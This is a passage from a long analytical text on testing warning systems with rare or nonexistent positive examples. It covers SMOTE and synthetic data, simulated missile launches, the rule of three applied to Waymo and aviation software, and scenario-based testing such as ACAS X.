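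Bayes' rule supports part of this. If the prior in the illustration rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, one signal is enough to make the odds even, instead of two. But the two-out-of-three rule fixed the size of the step without any calculation, and a tense month isn't the same sort of evidence as a radar track. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, as forces move about and crews become nervous, which would make each signal weaker evidence just when the procedure relies on it more. Barrett and colleagues leave this out of their model by assuming a constant rate of false alarms. A dead sensor is strong evidence of an attack only if sensors hardly ever fail for ordinary reasons.

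Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own base rate for crises. They took one in 50 years as the most likely rate, which counts only the Cuban Missile Crisis, and allowed for a range of zero to three. With these and other assumptions, they estimated the average chance that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm at 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. About half of that risk fell in crises, although crises took up less than one five-hundredth of the time. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure. Even so, the result suggests that an alarm's setting matters most in the few weeks of crisis, for which peacetime data are least informative.

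A program could worsen the old procedure's problem without anyone noticing. If the confidence scores from the Defense Innovation Unit's planned tool already account for the tension described in intelligence reports, and a commander then considers that tension again when interpreting the scores, it will be counted twice.

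## Making artificial examples of the rare event

Reweighting makes the known positives count for more, but a bank still has only the same 492 frauds to train on. Synthetic oversampling adds artificial positives to the training data so that a model might learn what frauds have in common instead of memorizing the few on record. The best-known method is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced in *SMOTE* (2002). *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works cite it, half of them outside computer science.

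### How SMOTE makes a new fraud

SMOTE creates an artificial positive in three steps:

1. Take a real positive, *x*.
2. Find the positives most similar to it (Chawla and colleagues used the nearest five) and pick one of them at random.
3. Draw a random number *r* between 0 and 1, and place the new positive at *x* + *r*(neighbor − *x*).

Suppose two numbers describe each payment, the amount and the minutes since the previous payment on the same card. One fraud was for €100 after 10 minutes, and its neighbor was for €300 after 4 minutes. The difference between them is €200 and −6 minutes. If *r* is 0.25, the new fraud is for €150 after 8.5 minutes. If *r* is 0.8, it is for €260 after 5.2 minutes. Both new payments go into the training data as frauds, although nobody made them.

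Each new point lies on the straight line between two real frauds. (The pseudo-code in the original paper draws a separate *r* for each number, so its points can land anywhere in the rectangle between the two.) Either way, an artificial fraud can't be larger than the largest real one or follow the previous payment sooner than any real one did. SMOTE can fill the gaps between known frauds, but it can't generate a new kind of fraud that lies outside their range.

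SMOTE produces too few points near the outer edge of the known positives, where the least typical ones are. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that the density of SMOTE's points falls toward zero at that edge. The sparse zone is very narrow when SMOTE uses five neighbors and has plenty of data. Choosing from more neighbors makes the points more varied but widens the zone.

Filling the gaps between rare examples can still help a model that handles those gaps badly. Chawla and colleagues used mammogram data with 260 abnormal examples and 10,923 normal ones. When they copied the abnormal examples, the decision tree fitted a tiny region around each one. SMOTE instead added new examples between the abnormal ones, which produced larger regions and a smaller tree that recognized more of the abnormal cases.

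Enlarging the box assumes that whatever lies between two positives is also positive. This is less likely to hold as positives get rarer, because the positive nearest to a given one may then be quite different from it. In launch data, SMOTE might average a short-range missile whose engine burns for one minute with an intercontinental missile whose engine burns for three, and produce an example with a two-minute burn that matches no missile any country has built.

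### Weak and strong classifiers

The largest independent comparison that Intharah and colleagues review, from 2019, tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets. On average, SMOTE raised discrimination from 0.81 to 0.88 for a decision tree and from 0.86 to 0.90 for a support vector machine. The best of the other methods improved on SMOTE by less than 0.01. But the comparison did not test a strong modern classifier or an adjusted threshold.

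In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) tested SMOTE, three variants and plain copying on 73 data sets with seven classifiers. SMOTE raised the weakest classifier's discrimination score from 0.67 to 0.80. The strongest classifier, CatBoost, which is similar to XGBoost, scored 0.889 without artificial data and 0.887 with SMOTE. A bank with a weak classifier would therefore gain more by replacing it than by adding artificial frauds.

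Elor and Averbuch-Elor's experiment also helps explain why so many earlier papers favored SMOTE. SMOTE seemed to help all seven classifiers when they picked its settings by looking at the test results, but the benefit disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost when they picked the settings on separate data. Intharah and colleagues found that in about half of 71 studies in this field, researchers had chosen settings on the same data they used for evaluation.

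The other explanation for SMOTE's gains is that it has much the same effect as moving the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 50 percent, SMOTE raised CatBoost's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.44 to 0.53. Moving the threshold without SMOTE also gave 0.53. Intharah and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests. SMOTE did better than untouched data in 84 percent of comparisons on a measure that depends on the threshold, but in only 50 percent on the area under the ROC curve and 34 percent on the area under the precision-recall curve.

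SMOTE can also make predictions worse. Intharah and colleagues tried it with TabPFN-3.5, a model for tables of data that, unlike the others, is already trained on a huge number of artificial data sets. Across 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered the model's discrimination by a median of 0.017 and its precision-recall area by 0.032. SMOTE also worsens calibration, as other forms of rebalancing do.

*Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) is somewhat more favorable to SMOTE. It compared more than 40 methods on 57 data sets, with XGBoost as the standard classifier, and found that no method was best overall. On two-class tasks, methods that add or remove data had an average F1 score of 60.8 out of 100, about the same as plain XGBoost. Methods that change the weights or penalties during training averaged 68.4, although a lower threshold might have produced part of that gain. On tasks with three or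 more classes, SMOTE came first with 75.8, against 74.6 for plain XGBoost. SMOTE may therefore have some use in a program that sorts missiles into types, but a gain of about one point is small.

Inventors of new variants usually report much better results. In their own papers, the new variants beat SMOTE in 79 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. Intharah and colleagues argue that another variant for this kind of data should no longer count as a contribution in itself, and the independent tests support that view.

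### The check: train on synthetic data, test on real data

Generative models learn the overall pattern of a data set and draw new cases from it. Simulators compute new cases from rules or physics that people have written down. Unlike SMOTE, neither method is limited to cases that lie between pairs of known positives, so both can produce more variety but can also go wrong in more ways.

The standard check is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. Engineers set aside part of the real data, including some real positives, and fit the generator to the rest. They train one classifier only on the generator's output and another on real data, then test both on the data they set aside. If the two do about equally well, the generator has captured most of what the task requires. Engineers often plan to add artificial cases to the real ones instead of replacing them, and then it is fairer to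 compare training on real data alone with training on the mixture.

Engineers need real positives in the test data to calculate the classifier's sensitivity. They must set those positives aside before generating artificial ones, just as they must before plain copying. If the €300 fraud in the example belongs to the test data but an engineer runs SMOTE before separating training from test, the artificial €260 fraud goes into the training data even though it is weighted four-fifths towards a test case.

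Oversampling before splitting the data is a common mistake in medicine, where SMOTE creates artificial patient records. Intharah and colleagues describe an investigation that found more than 20 studies with near-perfect scores for predicting premature birth. The scores fell sharply when the investigators split the data first. From a random sample of papers that apply SMOTE in any field, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37 percent make this mistake. They also found no study, in medicine or elsewhere, showing that artificial examples improved decisions, although artificial patients often raise sensitivity at the default threshold.

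### Artificial payments

Banks also want synthetic data because privacy law restricts the sharing of real payment data. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, tested four generators on 590,540 online card payments, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. A classifier trained on real payments had a discrimination of 0.90. Classifiers trained on synthetic payments ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.81.

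Sajja also measured how badly generators distort the way fraudsters behave over time. A thief testing a stolen card often makes several payments within minutes, and members of a fraud ring share devices. She divided the gap between synthetic and real data by the gap between two random halves of the real data, so a perfect generator would score 1. She measured device sharing on a different data set, from Amazon.

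| Source of training data | Discrimination on real payments | Distortion of timing and bursts | Distortion of device sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real payments | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| TVAE | 0.81 | 24 | 89 |
| CTGAN | 0.80 | 32 | 100 |
| TabularARGN | 0.68 | 36 | 17 |
| GaussianCopula | 0.52 | 39 | 82 |

All four generators produce each payment separately, so they have no mechanism for making one payment quickly follow another. In CTGAN's data, the share of fraudulent cards that made more than three payments in an hour was 36 percentage points lower than in the real data. A bank that tuned its fraud rules on these synthetic data would set them badly.

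Sajja concludes that the standard check doesn't predict such failures, but her figures only partly support this. The generators rank in the same order on the check as on timing. The order differs only for device sharing, which comes from the other data set. She also had to assign the artificial payments to cards at random, because the generators don't produce card numbers, and this alone would break up most bursts. Still, a bank can't tell from one average score which pattern is missing.

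Simulators can't produce a fraud that their programmers didn't think of. Sajja mentions PaySim, which imitates mobile payments by following hand-written rules. It does reproduce bursts of activity, because its programmers wrote them into the rules.

Most recent work adds artificial frauds to real ones, a more modest goal than replacing the data. *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026) surveys several projects that use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic cases. The projects judge these models by whether they improve a fraud classifier. One such model, *EmDT* (2026), led to better fraud classification than other deep generators. Independent evidence is thin. Intharah and colleagues found one comparison that included generative models, and on most of its 13 data sets a strong classifier did about as well without rebalancing as with it.

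### Generated crashes

Carmakers have enormous amounts of data, but hardly any of it shows a crash. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. An average American driver crashes about once in 500,000 miles. If only a share ρ of the cases in the data is useful for learning about safety, then, under a simplifying assumption, the learning signal from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the signal from the useful cases alone. If one case in a million is useful, the variance is at least a million times as large. The useful cases include both crashes and near misses, because a program also has to learn how drivers avoid crashes.

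Many developers now hope to produce such cases with world models, which are programs that generate video of what will happen next if a car follows a given path. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two leading models on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. The models had learned from recordings in which nearly every dangerous moment ended safely. Starting half a second before impact, they generated a crash in only 9 and 12 percent of the scenes. In the rest, the car left its given path, the vehicles stopped getting closer, or the other vehicle swerved or vanished.

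The researchers then corrected the generator with footage of real crashes, training a model on 6,194 such clips together with ordinary driving. The new model generated the crash in 86 percent of the scenes, and a false crash in 8 percent of 50 harmless clips from the same source. It was also more useful for choosing a path. On 200 difficult scenes where only one of two planned paths would succeed, choosing with the new model gave a driving score of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for one of the older models and 0.96 for a perfect choice.

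Some evidence suggests that artificial hazards also help on real roads. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera images. Briefly training a driving model on the edited scenes made it brake much more reliably, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar objects and to completely real scenes. *M4World* (2026) adapted a generator using a few clips of trucks carrying trees, which are rare. Adding 500 synthetic clips to 50,000 real ones raised the share of these trucks that a detector found to 69.7 percent. Both projects started from real data, either street images or a few clips of the trucks.

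Results on generated scenes alone are harder to interpret. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) created dangerous scenes aimed at the weaknesses of particular driving programs and retrained the programs on them. Each program improved most on the scenes designed against it. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) can generate realistic video of unusual events, such as a tiger on the road, but that doesn't show that a car would learn to stop for the tiger. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator may produce scenes that are dangerous only according to its own scoring rule, so better results on them may not mean safer driving on real roads.

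People still have to decide what to generate. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a written request into a simulated driving scene and then varies it. Its data set covers kinds of scenes its makers already knew were rare, such as pedestrians crossing in unusual ways and encounters with emergency vehicles.

### Simulated launches

Launch detection is in a similar position to driving. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, expect the military to fill the gaps in its launch data with simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles. If the intelligence is wrong, the training data will be wrong too. A program trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. They also fear there may be too few real launches to check the result.

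That fear is probably exaggerated for familiar missiles, since the Space Force has decades of recorded launches. Engineers could hold back every launch of one type of missile, simulate that type from physics and intelligence, train the program on the simulations and count how many of the real launches it catches. They should hold back the whole type because a random split would put nearly identical launches in both the training and test data. Repeating this for several types would show how inaccurate such simulations usually are before anyone relies on one for a missile that hasn't flown yet.

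Artificial examples of large salvos are harder to check. Engineers could imitate a salvo by overlaying recordings of single launches, much as *ReactBench-AD* inserts pedestrians into real streets, and compare the result with recordings of Iran's strikes in 2024. This would show whether the method works for regional missiles, but engineers would have to assume that it also works for hundreds of intercontinental missiles.

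### Simulated nuclear attacks

SMOTE can't make artificial examples of a nuclear attack because it needs at least two real ones, a starting point *x* and a neighbor, and there are none. Elor and Averbuch-Elor had to drop three data sets with fewer than eight positives because SMOTE failed on them. A generative model trained on past launches would have the same flaw as the driving models, but worse, because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks to correct it with.

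Engineers can simulate a nuclear attack by specifying how many missiles are launched, from which silos and at which targets. Planners' assumptions and flaws in the simulator are known risks, but nobody can measure how much they matter. Engineers can still run the trained program on decades of real launches and count how often it wrongly reports a nuclear attack, but they can't calculate its sensitivity to real nuclear attacks. If the program flags 99 of 100 simulated attacks, its sensitivity to simulated attacks is about 99 percent, and a million more simulations would only make that estimate more precise.

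A somewhat better test would use attacks that a separate team simulated from different assumptions. If a program failed, it would have learned the first team's habits. We could trust it a little more if it passed, though both teams might share the same mistaken idea of how a nuclear war would begin.

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Alice Saltini imagines how trust in a warning system trained on synthetic data could go wrong. Her fictional story is set in 2029, during a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. The United States has relied on the system for four years, and it has detected every test launch without error. It then reports a barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines. The operator has no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack. Some people later blame the false alarm on an unusual combination of a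 routine submarine drill and strange atmospheric conditions, but nobody can establish the cause. Saltini uses the story to argue for a moratorium on neural networks in nuclear command systems until people can fully explain what the networks do.

An invented case can show how people could misread a good record, though not how likely such a failure is. Detecting every test launch is evidence of high sensitivity to test launches, but not of a low false positive rate, and the fictional system fails through a false positive. Better simulated attacks might not have prevented this, because the missing examples were negatives, such as harmless but odd events during a war. Engineers can simulate those too, and check at least some of them against real sensor readings from naval exercises, bad weather and past crises.

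## What a record without failures can prove

In Saltini's story, people came to trust the warning system because it detected every test launch for four years. Hospitals, carmakers and aircraft builders also have records without failures, and a short calculation shows how high a failure rate such a record still allows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed 30 operations of one kind and no patient has died. If each patient had a 20 percent chance of dying, the odds against 30 survivals in a row would be about 800 to 1, so the risk is almost certainly lower than that. But if the risk were 5 percent, about one surgeon in five would still have no deaths in 30 operations, so this record can't rule out a 5 percent risk.

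Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would give a clean record only a 5 percent chance. If *p* is the probability of failure in one trial and *n* is the number of independent trials, that rate solves

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no failure. For the surgeon's 30 operations, the bound is 10 percent. The true risk may be far lower, but 30 operations are too few to show that. A single death would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

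The rule assumes that trials are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that future trials will be like past ones. If the surgeon starts taking sicker patients, the 10 percent no longer applies.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

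That distance is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have only a 55 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company that succeeded Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, adjusted for the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

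| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These numbers show that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, at least on the streets where the cars drove. The human figure for any injury includes an upward correction for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Three serious crashes is a small count and could rise slightly, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it hasn't yet obtained the police report. But if the human figure is right, even about nine crashes, the top of the 95 percent range for a count of three, would be a reduction of 85 percent.

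Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none over that distance, the rule of three would only put the upper limit on their death rate at about the human rate. The company says it doesn't have enough miles for a comparison and doesn't report deaths separately. Its data on head-on crashes, which are often deadly, are just as limited. Nine set off an airbag, against 13 expected of human drivers, and that difference could be chance.

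Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because it has driven few miles on freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says this is normal practice in safety research, and it is a fair way to measure the service's record so far. But the fleet now drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so a version that had driven for three months without a death would still have an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Waymo uses a separate internal review to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

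Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive enough test miles to prove autonomous cars safe before selling rides in them. Their conclusion has held up well, since Waymo has nearly reached the 275 million miles they said such proof would take, but only by carrying paying passengers.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a much stricter target. They want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number came from an overall goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate.

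By the rule of three, showing directly that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates that are too low to test directly by multiplying the rates of independent parts. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate high enough to test, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This doesn't work for two copies of the same program, because software fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, rather than from wear, and both copies will fail on the same input.

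*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, examines possible ways to show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. It considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies of the program running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

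Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could fix bugs one by one and extrapolate from how quickly the program improves, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

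Separate teams could also write their own versions of the same program, and the versions could vote. This would work like the hydraulic systems if the versions failed independently. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and checking that they don't at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the original problem would.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a parallel result with Bayes' rule. Suppose we know nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand, treat all rates as equally likely, and then watch it run for *T* hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

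*T* / (*T* + *t*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only 50 percent. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, we would already need to have seen a billion. Someone can claim more on less evidence only by already believing strongly that the program is good, and that belief has to come from something other than the test.

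### What regulators accept instead

Since no test can establish the number for software, aviation regulators rely on other kinds of evidence, such as redundancy. In its guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked designers to assume that any single part could fail during a flight, however improbable, and to make sure the aircraft could still land safely. The replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps the rule against single failures and has a section on common causes that could defeat several backups at once.

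For software, the main evidence is design assurance, which means controlling how people write and check the program. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. Software whose failure would have worse consequences must pass more checks, with more of them done by someone other than the author. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, gives no method for predicting a failure rate from the development record. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

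Regulators and companies also introduce new technology in stages, so that early failures do limited harm. In the 1980s regulators let twin-engined airliners fly farther from the nearest airport as their engines built up a good record. When Waymo enters a new city, it first drives with a specialist in the car, then carries only employees, and then opens to the public.

Airliners are extremely safe, so the combination of these measures evidently works, but nobody has shown that a given amount of checking produces a given failure rate. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of tiny accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong, and not because anyone was dishonest. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification with flight software that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and two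 of the aircraft crashed within five months. Congress then passed a law on certification, and the FAA's 2024 guidance accordingly puts more weight on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

Machine learning fits badly into design assurance. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that meet a requirement. A trained network's behavior depends on a huge number of values that an algorithm set from data, and hardly any of them corresponds to a requirement someone wrote. It is also hard to show that the training data covered the situations the aircraft will meet. This seems a bigger problem than the non-determinism that EUROCAE, a European standards body, describes as fundamental to AI, because a trained network can be made to give the same output for the same input every time.

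The new rules are unfinished. A joint committee has worked on guidelines for machine learning since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) hoped to publish them in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists them as a draft due at the end of December. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that the agency had not responded to public comments as of September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA expects its rules to maintain the current level of safety, but that doesn't settle how a manufacturer could show that a learned program meets the old target.

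### The false-track filter

The rule of three applies to the Space Force's filter, which discarded no real event in the trial that Sodders described. The trial probably included so many false tracks that chance hardly affects the 80 percent reduction. The trial provides much weaker evidence that the filter never discards a real launch, because *n* counts only the real events.

The Space Force hasn't published that number. Suppose the trial's 100,000 tracks had the usual mix of 1,200 false tracks to one real event. Then about 83 of them were real events, and a trial with no losses is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3/83, or about 3.6 percent. With five or six real events a month, a filter with that miss rate would lose one about every five months. These figures depend heavily on the assumed mix.

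| Real events in the trial | Highest miss rate that zero losses allow |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 83 (usual mix) | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50,000 (half of all tracks) | 0.006% |

The engineers may well have added launches from the archives, which would be the sensible way to run such a trial. But even the correct row of the table would be too optimistic if the launches weren't independent. If the 83 events were missiles fired in 20 salvos, each with one type of missile and one launch site, the filter would probably catch or miss most of the missiles in a salvo together. The trial would then provide little more evidence than 20 independent events.

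The rule also fails if the engineers used the same tracks to choose the filter's threshold, because zero losses would then show only that they had set it low enough to keep those tracks. A proper test would need 3,000 previously unused launches to lower the bound to one in 1,000. Collecting that many from new events would take about 46 years at the Space Force's apparent rate, so most would have to come from older recordings, whose launches may not resemble those in the next war.

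### Attack assessment

No warning system has ever faced a real nuclear attack, so for missed attacks the number of trials, *n*, is zero. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)⁰, which equals 1 whatever *p* is. The record is therefore equally consistent with a system that would catch every attack and one that would miss every attack. More years without an attack don't change this, because they add no trials.

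The same years do provide some evidence about false alarms, because every harmless launch gives an assessment program a chance to raise one. Demonstrating the false positive rate of one in 10,000 launches from the earlier example would take 30,000 harmless launches. That would take more than 400 years of new launches, but a program can process recorded ones very quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a month could meet even their requirement after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The obstacle for attack assessment is therefore getting enough real recordings that the engineers haven't already used, rather than computing time.

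Redundancy also helps against false alarms. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false indication of attack once a year, lasting ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, the false indications will overlap about once in 26,000 years. As with software versions, the weakness is that both errors can have a common cause, such as a fault in a program that processes data from both systems. Requiring both to indicate an attack also makes a real one easier to miss, by an amount nobody can measure.

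In its 2024 guidance, the FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the usual probability requirements because evacuations vary too much for the agency to define suitable scenarios. It asks instead for particular design features or specific demonstrations. A government could treat attack assessment the same way, without claiming to know its sensitivity, although the FAA can learn from real evacuations.

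Even for false alarms, the long record is weaker evidence than it looks. The third conference in the American procedure, which would put the decision to the president, isn't known to have ever taken place. If we count 50 years without one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 percent a year for false alarms that get that far. But the sensors and software changed many times in those years. The processing software that the Space Force accepted in September 2025 has run for little more than a year, and a record of that length without such an alarm would only give an upper bound of two or three a year.

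The risk is greatest in a crisis, but most of the 50 years were also calm, and Barrett and colleagues allowed for at most three crises in that time. The approximation 3/*n* is too inaccurate for so few trials, so the exact formula is needed. Three crises without a serious false alarm would still be compatible with a 63 percent chance of one in the next crisis.

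## Testing by scenario and by searching for failures

Kalra and Paddock calculated that mileage alone could not practically prove a car safe, and most of those miles would be uneventful anyway. Carmakers therefore also use scenario-based testing, in which engineers describe a dangerous situation and put the car into it, usually in a simulator. Aviation engineers test collision-avoidance systems in much the same way. The method looks promising for missile warning because engineers can simulate a situation that has never happened.

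### From a sentence to a test run

Engineers start with a functional scenario, a description in words such as "a car in the next lane cuts in front of the automated car." They turn it into a logical scenario by giving each quantity a range. The automated car might be 10 to 60 km/h faster than the other car, and the cut-in might come between half a second and four seconds before the two would collide. Engineers then choose one value from each range, such as 60 km/h and 1.7 seconds, to get a concrete scenario they can run in a simulator or on a test track.

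The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, specifies which of these runs a car has to survive. It must avoid the collision if the time left at the moment of the cut-in is more than

*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where *v* is the difference in speed, β is the car's braking power (6 m/s²), ρ is the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time until the brakes reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 60 km/h this gives 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 meters. For a shuttle with standing passengers the regulation assumes much gentler braking in a cut-in, so the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

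A cut-in described by two quantities is easy to test thoroughly, but a realistic scenario also has features such as road curvature, rain, glare and other traffic. Ten quantities with ten values each produce 10 billion concrete scenarios, so engineers have to choose which ones to run.

### Catalogues in the rules for driverless cars

The EU regulation sorts scenarios into three groups. Nominal scenarios are ordinary traffic, critical ones are unlikely or difficult conditions such as heavy rain or a low sun that blinds the cameras, and failure scenarios involve a broken component. A minimum set covers lane changes, turning, emergency braking, pedestrians, motorway entrances and exits, and toll stations. DGITM, the French government's transport directorate, describes the core of this approach as about ten "essential" scenarios that every system must be tested on (DGITM, 2025).

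Manufacturers have to generate further scenarios themselves, from recorded traffic or from expert knowledge of what could go wrong. They must support their choice of values with evidence such as accident data. Under the regulation, they should also not limit critical scenarios to previously observed values, which is sensible advice for any rare event.

The catalogue is most concrete for automated parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) set out tests for approving such systems for sale in unlimited numbers. One test puts a small object in the car's path at eight kinds of place, including behind a curve and near the top of a ramp, and the car has to stop each time. The object is the size of the smallest road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect. Approval authorities can ask for more scenarios. A list like this can be reasonably complete because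 the car is in a parking area and never goes faster than 30 km/h.

Open roads are too varied for a fixed set of tests, and the newest international rules rely less on them. The United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the rules on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists virtual, track and real-world tests as sources of that evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts depended more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail criteria.

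Regulators can still run tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Under an April 2026 proposal to clarify the draft, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors would choose these tests taking into account the scenarios and claims in the manufacturer's safety case. This makes false claims easier to catch than scenarios the manufacturer left out.

The draft rules require a car to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, made the related complaint that this is hard to enforce without an objective measure. It also warned that a safety case could become a paperwork exercise without independent evaluation. Both objections are fair. A safety case can cover much more than a fixed test, but its result is less clear and it is only as good as the people who review it.

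Engineers can't work out a crash rate from even a very long catalogue of scenarios without the exposure distribution, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real operation. The EU regulation suggests a rough target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a car could pass every scenario in the catalogue without showing whether it meets that target. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard for evaluating scenarios, therefore considers how often they occur as well as how critical and complex they are. A French methods paper, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, treats statistical representativeness and the handling of extreme cases as open questions in choosing scenarios.

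### Millions of simulated encounters

Aviation has a good exposure distribution for mid-air collisions. Airliners carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The FAA developed ACAS X to replace the older system, TCAS, and in September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted it as the next standard. Mid-air collisions are far too rare to use for comparing the two systems, so the developers ran simulations and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

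The simulated flights come from encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft move when they come close to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built its model from many radar recordings of the whole US airspace. A simulator samples the aircraft's starting positions and speeds from the model, then the pilots' actions second by second. Dangerous encounters therefore occur in the simulations about as often as the radar data suggest.

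Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the results for several sets of encounters.

| Simulated encounters | Near-collisions with TCAS | Near-collisions with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.2 million | 4.4 per 10,000 | 3.6 per 10,000 | 17% |
| 6.0 million | 2.2 per 10,000 | 1.7 per 10,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 411 per 10,000 | 187 per 10,000 | 54% |

ACAS X was safer than TCAS on all three sets of encounters, and on another set it also gave about half as many alerts. But the safety benefit was three times as large on the last set as on the first. The last set is much more dangerous, since about 4 percent of its encounters ended in a near-collision when the aircraft used TCAS. A single estimate of how much safer ACAS X is therefore depends on which set is judged most like real flying.

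### Searching for the most likely collision

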